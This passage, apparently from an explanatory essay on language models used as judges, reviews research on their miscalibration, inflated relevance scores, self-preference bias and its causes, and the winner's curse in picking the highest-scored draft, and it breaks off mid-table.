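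The study is a poor guide to chatbots because its questions had definite answers and most of its tests used models that had learned to predict text but had not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after that training. The training raised the average ECE from 6 points to 19, and adding the usual chat format raised it to 22. Accuracy improved by about 5 points over the same steps, even though the models' scores became a less accurate measure of how often they were right. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar miscalibration in their own assistant models, but adjusting the temperature removed much of it.

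Results for recent commercial models vary a lot. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 of them 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others were close to impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The human in this selection of the results was a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question:

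| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Someone who guessed every answer and always gave 25% as their confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models had higher (worse) scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right more than twice as often as a guesser, but its Brier score was nearly twice as high because it was very confident when it was wrong. It was one of the newest models in the test, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

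*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a similar difference between two later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6-sol also gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, which makes them hard to rank by confidence.

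Those studies tested models on their own answers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested models as judges of existing texts, such as summaries, by asking whether each text was faithful to its source. With plain instructions, the calibration error was 10.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12.7 for GPT-5.4 and 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Hsiao told the judges they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue both sides before deciding, the errors fell to 8.1, 9.1 and 11.2 points. The warning produced nearly all the improvement, and accuracy stayed about the same.

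Relevance is less definite than faithfulness to a source, which is fairly definite. When experts rated both qualities on one of Hsiao's sets of summaries, their agreement was 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.40 for relevance, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Overrated relevance in search

The most detailed recent evidence on inflated relevance scores comes from search. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters grade passages from TREC, a search evaluation, on its scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and compared the grades with those of TREC's human assessors. The table below shows the results for the 2019 passages. The last two columns give the average probability that the model assigned to its own grade, first when it correctly called a passage relevant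 (a grade of 2 or 3) and then when it did so wrongly.

| Model | Graded too high | Graded too low | Mean bias | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8% | 8.4% | +0.74 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7% | 12.2% | +0.56 | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2% | 10.5% | +0.56 | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0% | 10.3% | +0.46 | 97.7% | 97.6% |

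Results for the 2020 passages were similar, with 45% to 67% of the grades too high. Most of the errors were mild. The models often gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2, but seldom a 3.

Some of this pattern comes from the collection and would appear even if the models made mistakes at random. A passage that deserves a 0 can only be misgraded upward, so a collection with many irrelevant passages will produce more upward errors than downward ones.

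The models inflated grades unevenly. Qwen graded 47% of the passages too high, 10% too low and 43% correctly, so some passages overtook others or drew level with them. The confidence figures cannot be used to find the errors, because all four models gave about the same confidence for wrong grades as for right ones.

Yu and colleagues also had the models compare passages in pairs, once in each order. The verdict changed with the order for 24% to 45% of the pairs, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties. Ties occurred in nearly a third of the comparisons between a best passage and an irrelevant one, and more often when both passages were relevant. In about three-quarters of the ties, the model was more than 95% confident in both contradictory verdicts.

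But when the verdict stayed the same in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Asking twice was therefore a far better way to judge a verdict's reliability than using the model's confidence. A developer could treat a changed verdict as a sign that the judge can't tell the two drafts apart.

### The goldfish test

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers took passages that both the human assessors and the model had graded irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", they tried three additions:

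- a real answer that avoids the words of the query, by saying that these orange cyprinids keep increasing in size throughout their lives in suitable conditions
- a useless sentence that presents the words "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping
- the query itself, "do goldfish grow"

Adding the real answer to unrelated text mostly raised the grade to 1 or 2. Yu and colleagues take this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words, but a 2 seems fair because TREC's scale reserves a 3 for passages devoted to the query.

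The other two sentences, a useless one and a repeat of the query, should not have changed the grades. With Gemma, the useless sentence raised grades about as much as the real answer did, while Qwen still gave mostly 0s. Repeating the query had a stronger effect. Gemma then graded most of the irrelevant passages as perfectly relevant, though Mistral's and Qwen's grades were largely unaffected.

Length also affected the grades. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shorten and lengthen passages and check that the meaning was the same. All four judges gave the shortened versions lower grades, though some of these may have lost a useful detail that the check missed. Lengthening tended to raise the grades of passages that had started low, but it sometimes lowered those of highly relevant ones. Switching between the active and passive voice made little difference.

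### From search passages to chatbot replies

The keyword effect should worry chatbot developers most. A draft might begin, "So you live in the city centre and would like to take up birdwatching!" This tells the user nothing new, but it repeats their message almost word for word, much as the third goldfish addition repeated the query. If the judge scores the draft higher for this repetition, only that draft's score rises, which can change which draft the user sees.

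The effect may be smaller among drafts than among passages, since nearly every reply to a birdwatcher will mention birds. A stronger judge would probably also be less affected, as Qwen was. The effect of length is harder to dismiss, because drafts often differ in length and a short reply can be what the user wanted.

The overrating rates probably don't carry over to chatbots. Search collections contain many irrelevant passages, whereas a good chatbot rarely writes an irrelevant draft. Its drafts are more like the pairs of relevant passages, for which the models' verdicts changed most often with the order. Yu and colleagues also used short queries and variations of a single prompt, whereas a chatbot's judge has to consider the whole conversation. The judges in the search study had not written the passages, so self-preference could inflate the scores further when a model rates its own drafts.

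*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. It compares GPT-5.4's ratings of the chatbot's replies with people's, on a scale from 0 to 2. For correctness, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44 and people averaged 1.24. For groundedness, or whether a reply sticks to the documents supplied, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67 and people averaged 1.63. GPT-5.4 is newer and much stronger than the four search models, but it still overrated correctness by a tenth of the scale.

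The averages make the judge look better than it is. Its agreement with people on individual replies, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness.

Not every language model used as a judge gives inflated scores. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had four open models rate how successful long conversations between strangers had been, and compared the ratings with the participants' own. The models used the scale very differently, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, consistently scored the conversations too low. A developer who assumed that all language models score too high, and subtracted a point from this model's ratings, would make them less accurate.

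The models predicted the order of the participants' ratings not much better than their level. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and the participants' was 0.32. The researchers then gave the models pairs of calls in which a customer booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent, and asked in which call the task was handled better. Human raters agreed with one another 84% of the time. The best model agreed with the majority of raters 64.7% of the time, slightly less than the 65.0% achieved by always choosing the shorter call.

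## Whether models rate their own writing too highly

A model that rates its own reply above the others may be right, because its reply may be the best one. Self-preference is only the part of the rating that the reply's quality doesn't justify.

A lenient judge overrates everybody's replies, so a fair measure also has to subtract general inflation. With s as the judge's score and h as the mean human rating,

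self-preference = (average of s − h for the judge's own replies) − (average of s − h for other models' replies)

Suppose a judge gives its own replies an average of 8.5 and other models' replies 7.5, while people give the same replies 7.0 and 6.5. The judge rates its own replies one point higher than the others. People also rate them higher, but by half a point, so the other half point is self-preference.

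*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that studies have typically measured the full lead a model gives its own writing over other writing, which penalises a model for writing well. Human ratings could help correct for this, but they are slow and expensive, so most of the studies below use an answer key or the judgements of other models instead.

### Three measures of the same answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, shown in random order without the models' names. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and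 completeness, and ranked the eight answers with no ties.

The researchers calculated three things for each judge:

- **Own-answer win rate:** the share of the other models' answers that the judge ranked below its own.
- **Score bias:** the judge's score for its own answer, minus the average score that the seven other judges gave the same answer.
- **Rank bias:** the average rank that the seven other judges gave the answer, minus the rank that its own judge gave it. A positive number means that its own judge placed it closer to first.

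These are the results. The two columns of average ranks follow from the win rates and rank biases.

| Judge | Own answer's rank from itself | From the others | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
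| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

The win rate is the least useful of the three measures because it mostly reflects the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.8 27B has a win rate of only 18.8% for its own answers, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

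Score bias compares judges' scores for the same answer, but it also depends on how strict each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than the other judges did, yet still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, presumably because it scored the other models' answers lower still. Terra's negative score bias would therefore not stop it from favoring its own replies in a system that sends the highest-scored one.

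Rank bias avoids both problems but has an upper limit. The other judges gave Opus's answers an average rank of 2.0, so its rank bias could not have been much higher than 1.0, and it was 0.97. Opus may favour its own writing as strongly as Terra does, but the limit would hide it.

The result held when the researchers changed the procedure. On 100 of the questions, the judges ranked the answers for overall quality without any criteria, and the average rank bias was 1.26 places. When the researchers labelled every answer to 200 questions with the name of the model that wrote it, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. The bias varied much less between medical specialties than between judges, ranging from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

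Ansari and colleagues also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations and judge the conversations after two, four, six and eight messages. The average rank bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half that for single answers. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best conversations after two messages and the worst after eight. Its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias stayed positive throughout.

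Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so rank bias measures disagreement among language models. The physicians might agree with GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the other seven judges. But the eight judges can't all be right about their own answers, because the ranks from one to eight average 4.5 and the judges gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4. Whatever the correct order is, they placed their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average. The physicians' review could show which judges overrated their own answers most, but it can't change that average.

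That figure is a little lower than 1.22 because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. The outside judges therefore rank each answer slightly lower than they should.

### How much of it is uncertainty

A judge can overrate its own answers without favouring them because they are its own, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in their ICML paper *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Many studies look for self-preference by counting how often a judge votes for its own answer when a competitor's is better. But a judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it.

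Their control works as follows:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

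If the judge is only guessing, it should choose the two wrong answers equally often, so the difference should be zero. For open-ended tasks, which have no wrong answers as such, the researchers used replies that other language models had judged worse than the reference.

They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 judges and nine datasets. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
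|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Short Python programs | 37.8% | 31.3% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B voted for its own wrong Python programs 37.8% of the time and for other models' wrong programs 31.3% of the time. Only the 6.5-point difference is left to explain, so its bias towards its own programs seems much stronger without this control.

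Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier measurements to the judge's uncertainty. (Their abstract describes this figure differently, but the body and the conclusion both support this reading.) Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The average includes cases with a reduction of more than 100%, where the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer to its own. Capping those at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

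Individual results differed widely from the average. More than a third of the original figure remained for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics and for Llama-3.3-70B on multiple-choice questions, and more than half remained for Gemma-2-9B on general requests. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias. This matters because the judges in this study were mostly from 2024, and today's chatbots use much stronger models.

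The control is also imperfect because one wrong answer can be far more persuasive than another. The researchers tried replacing the judge's answer only with answers that made the same mistake, or only with answers from models of similar ability, and the results barely changed. A more basic limit is that the control cancels out any preference for features that both wrong answers share, such as a style the judge likes. It therefore tests whether a judge prefers its own answers to similar ones, and a judge could pass while still overrating everything written in a familiar style.

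### Whether the objection reaches the medical result

Rank bias uses every answer, not only those on which the judge did badly, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. If all eight judges ranked at random, each judge's answer would get an average rank of 4.5 both from itself and from the others, and the rank bias would be zero.

Differences in uncertainty between judges could still produce some of the pattern, because random errors pull ranks towards the middle. A weak judge would therefore rank its own weak answers too high, which may explain the small biases of the two Qwen models. An accurate judge with excellent answers would rank them nearer the top than more error-prone judges would, which may explain Opus's result.

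But random error can't easily explain why models in the middle of the table also ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The other judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers an average rank of 4.7, about what random ranking would give, while Sol gave them 1.7. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also close to the middle, and each ranked its own answers about two-thirds of a place higher than the others did.

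A model could rate its own answers too highly because it makes the same error when it writes and when it judges. If it is wrong about the best drug for a condition, it will recommend the wrong drug when it writes and approve of that recommendation when it judges, even if another model wrote the answer. This still counts as self-preference, because the model rates its own answer higher than it deserves, but the cause is a gap in its knowledge. An answer key or the physicians' review could distinguish this from a preference for the model's own writing.

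Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on stronger models. Twelve models wrote programs and then judged, one test at a time, whether each program would pass. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct verdicts. For tests that a program failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that the program would pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had.

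Part of the reason could be that a better programmer makes subtler mistakes. To rule this out, the researchers counted only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program, depending on the other model. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the ratios are imprecise, but all were clearly above 1.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 was extreme. Ten of the twelve judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2, where 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its mistakes were rare but mostly concerned its own work. A model that fails to handle an empty list when writing a program may well miss the same error when checking it. Uncertainty therefore explains most of the self-preference in older studies of older models, but not all of it in newer ones.

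### Recognition, familiarity and shared habits

Much of the research on causes builds on work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own news summaries, and that models that were better at this favoured their own summaries more. This suggests that models give their own writing higher scores because they recognise it.

Later results weaken their evidence. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges and found that both chose other models' worse summaries more often than their own, by 18 to 23 percentage points.

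Pombal and colleagues found a link between recognition and leniency. They asked nine judges whether they had written each program. For programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own, the ratio of wrong passes was 1.88. For those it failed to recognise, the ratio was 0.72, so the judges were stricter with these than with other models' programs. But recognition may not cause the leniency. A program with more of a model's habits is easier for that model to recognise, and may also be more likely to contain mistakes that the model overlooks.

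The main rival explanation is that judges favour text they find familiar. A common measure of this is perplexity. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p_1, …, p_n, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i)

Text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns high probabilities to its tokens. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 10%, it is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that gives predictable text higher scores will favour its own writing even without recognising it as its own.

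Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, to test whether language models rate their own replies too highly. Most of the models chose the more predictable reply more often than people did. For most of the models, this tendency was about as strong when neither reply was their own.

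The researchers also measured GPT-4's self-preference against the human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The 52-point difference probably exaggerates the bias. People had preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, and some of the other 278 votes may have been slips or matters of taste. The researchers couldn't test whether familiarity caused GPT-4's bias, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities they needed.

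Two other studies found a similar pattern. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 favoured predictable summaries more than expert raters did. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable articles, although the articles' predictability didn't affect the experts' ratings. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that two older judges overrated likely sentences and underrated unlikely ones, compared with people.

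Later results suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that compared answers in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures as other models'.

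A third explanation is that the same habits shape how a model writes and how it judges. For example, a model might tend to start its answers with a caveat or end them with a summary, and give higher scores to other answers that do the same. Ansari and colleagues think shared style or preferred kinds of evidence may explain the medical result, since the judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names.

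Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for the effect of style by removing it. They gave ten models a list of 200 single-sentence ideas for a story and had each model choose the 20 it would use. Each model did this 30 times. The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the researchers had supplied the sentences, the selections contained none of the models' own wording.

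Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average bonus judges gave their own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores.

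This supports the idea that self-preference depends on wording, but counts against a simple version of the shared-habits explanation. The models' selections followed recognisable patterns, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. If models favour whatever they would have chosen themselves, they should have favoured their own selections even without any wording.

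### Telling the judge who wrote the reply

Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection for the judges as either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections with the first label scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their earlier ratings without labels, six of them raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

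The effect was smaller for research proposals and varied by criterion. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and the novelty score by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

In the medical study, by contrast, revealing who wrote each text slightly reduced self-preference. The labels were model names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", which a model may not connect with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. A developer who asks a chatbot to "rate your reply" is in effect using the label that raises scores, and can avoid it by not saying who wrote the reply.

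### Judges that prefer other models' replies

A model can also prefer other models' writing to its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models as judges on pairs of equally good replies. Two other models had scored every reply, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

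They then compared how often each judge chose its own reply with a baseline, which was how often it chose a given reply when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own reply 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured other models' replies, and three showed no clear preference.

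The result depends on whether the replies were equally good. In a check on difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification 79.8% of the time. If the two scoring models overrated one judge's style, that judge would seem biased against its own writing when it was actually correcting their error. But the differences between judges are large, and a developer should test whether a model favours its own writing rather than assume it does.

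### What reduces the bias

The most direct remedy is to use a judge from a different model family than the writer. This removes any preference the judge has for its own writing, although the two models may still share some tendencies from similar training data.

A panel of judges also helps. Pombal and colleagues replaced each judge's verdict with a majority vote of five models from different families, including the judge itself. For GPT-5's programs, the ratio of wrong passes fell from 20 to about 4. The ratios for instruction-following started much lower and did not clearly change. A panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members make, and the five judges shared some mistakes. They agreed more than chance would predict even on instructions that every model had failed to follow, where any pass was an error.

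Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare replies separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took a majority vote of the five verdicts. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The researchers describe the judges as originally scoring each reply separately, so the judges also switched from scoring to comparing, and it isn't clear which part of the procedure helped. The switch alone seems unlikely to be the reason, since Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in direct comparisons than in separate ratings.

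Clear criteria and more reasoning are less promising. Self-preference persisted in Pombal and colleagues' study even though the programs had completely objective tests. Increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort did not reduce it in a separate test on following instructions. After controlling for uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues still found that step-by-step reasoning helped some judges and made others worse.

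### When every candidate is the judge's own

Almost all of this research compares how a model scores its own writing with how it scores other models' writing. When a chatbot scores only its own drafts, self-preference changes their ranking only if it raises some drafts' scores more than others.

One can split the judge's score into parts:

s(x, y) = q(x, y) + b + c × f(x, y)

Here q is the score the reply deserves on the judge's scale, b is a fixed bonus for the judge's own writing, f is how familiar the reply is to the judge, and c is how much the judge overvalues familiarity. Adding b to every draft's score leaves their order unchanged, but the last term differs between drafts and can change the order.

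In this invented example, b is 1 point, and the familiarity bonus is 0.9 for the first reply and 0.2 for the second:

| Reply to the new birdwatcher | Deserved score | With the fixed bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take binoculars to the nearest park early in the morning | 7.0 | 8.0 | **8.9** |
| Open a window at dawn and learn to recognise one song a week | **7.5** | **8.5** | 8.7 |

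With only the fixed bonus, the chatbot would still send the second reply, which is the better one, but with both it sends the more ordinary advice. The fixed bonus still matters if the chatbot only sends replies that score at least 8, because both replies would then pass when neither should. It can also create ties at the top of the scale. If 10 is the maximum, a bonus of 1 gives the same score to replies that should get a 9 and a 10.

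The label experiment is the best evidence for a fixed bonus. Telling the judge that a selection was its own raised the score by about the same amount no matter who had made it. But that amount is an average, and individual selections may have gained more or less.

A familiarity bonus would push a chatbot towards typical replies. For example, it would favour a draft that compares time to a river over one that compares it to a pickpocket. This would harm interest scores more than relevance scores, since a reply is often interesting because the reader didn't expect it. A bonus for writing that the judge recognises as its own could have a similar effect, because some drafts are more characteristic of the model than others.

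The effect may be modest, partly because all the drafts come from the same model and so probably differ less in perplexity than replies from different models do. Some preference for predictable text is also justified. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that very improbable text is often defective, so only a preference stronger than people's would count as bias. The same study finds that the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. The drafts may therefore be typical mainly because the model writes that way, and its preferences as a judge may add little.

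The closest experiment to a chatbot filtering its own drafts used questions with right and wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. One model wrote an answer, and the same or another model accepted or rejected it. The researchers measured the benefit as

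gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the model's original 60%. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, only 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 9 points.

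Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When one model judged another's answers, it accepted more wrong ones the more its own solutions resembled the other model's.

Favouritism may not be the only reason for the small gains. Some models may already check their work while writing, which leaves fewer mistakes to find on a second look. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

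This experiment shows that a model can be bad at filtering its own answers, but it measured correctness and used yes-or-no verdicts, so it can't show whether a chatbot would pass over its most interesting draft. None of the other studies tests that directly either. Wataoka and colleagues compared replies from different models, and Ansari and colleagues had only one answer from each model to each question. A direct test would have one model write many drafts for each message, then have both the model and a group of people rate how interesting they are. If the model's ratings fell more steeply than people's as the drafts became less predictable, the model would be overrating typical replies relative to unusual ones.

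## Why the highest-scored reply is worse than its score

The reply with the highest score will usually be worse than its score, even if the judge is unbiased, meaning that its scores for the same reply would average out to the reply's true quality over many scorings. The top reply usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the judge happened to overrate it.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for people who choose between options by their estimated value. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. The effect, also called the winner's curse, is weaker when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some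 of the paper's simulated figures in 2007, but the pattern stayed the same.

### The size of the overstatement

Replies to the same prompt usually do differ in quality, so a useful model needs both quality and noise. Let q be a reply's true quality and e the judge's error:

s = q + e

Both q and s are measured from the average of all the replies the chatbot might write to the prompt. If q and e are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, the scores have a standard deviation of σ_s = √(σ_q² + σ_e²), and their correlation with quality is

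r = σ_q / σ_s

Since r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, a reply with a score of s has an expected quality of r²s. Now let κ_N be the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give it as about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. On average, then,

winner's score = κ_N σ_s

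winner's quality = r² κ_N σ_s = r κ_N σ_q

If quality and noise vary equally, σ_s is 1.41 times σ_q, r is 0.71 and r² is 0.5. In standard deviations of quality above the average reply, the results are:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

With four candidates, the chosen reply seems to be 1.46 standard deviations better than average but is really 0.73 better, which is still much better than a random draft. Going from 4 candidates to 16 improves the reply by 0.52 but raises its score by 1.04, so a developer who tracks progress by the winning score will see twice the real improvement.

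Multiplying every score by r² would remove the overstatement on average without changing the winner. But the overstatement can be larger if the system accepts only scores above a threshold. Suppose the true score of every thought a group-chat agent has is one standard deviation of noise below the threshold for speaking. Only the 16% that noise raises above the threshold will pass, and by Hu and Tang's formula, their scores will be too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

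Hu and Tang also measured the effect in systems that improve themselves. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and the software kept the rewrite that scored best on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. The noise came from the small number of questions rather than a judge's opinion, but picking the highest score works the same way in both cases. The normal model predicted these ratios fairly well, with an average error of 0.064, but overestimated them where a few rewrites were disastrous.

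### Recovery

Recovery measures how much of the possible benefit of selection a judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality) / (quality of the best candidate − average quality)

Recovery is 100% for a judge that always finds the best candidate and 0% for one that chooses at random. In the model, the judge's choice is r κ_N σ_q better than average and the best candidate is κ_N σ_q better than average, so recovery is r for any number of candidates.

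This result, which Landesberg also derives, assumes that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, that the judge is equally noisy about every candidate, and that there are no ties. The correlation must also be the one among candidates for the same prompt.

In the birdwatching example near the start, the judge chose a reply that people rated 5.5, when the average was 5.75 and the best reply was rated 7.0. Its recovery was therefore −0.25 / 1.25, or −20%. The correlation between the judge's four scores and the human ratings was also −0.20, but with only four replies the match is a coincidence.

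### The Chatbot Arena study

Landesberg tested how well GPT-5 could choose replies to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate replies, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (one written under different instructions) and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored them one at a time from 0 to 100.

Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data, and does not show that the reference scores are human ratings. They probably come from an evaluation that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. These are the results:

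| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all replies | 0.47 |
| Correlation among replies to the same prompt | 0.27 |
| Pairs of candidates with tied scores | 67% |
| Prompts for which GPT-5 chose the best candidate | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

GPT-5 got about a fifth of the possible gain, while a developer who saw only the 0.47 might expect about half. It found the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

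The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is the better guide. To calculate it, one subtracts the average score for each prompt from the scores of its replies, does the same with the reference scores, and correlates what is left. This removes any agreement about which prompts are easy. An invented example shows how misleading that agreement can be:

| Reply | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
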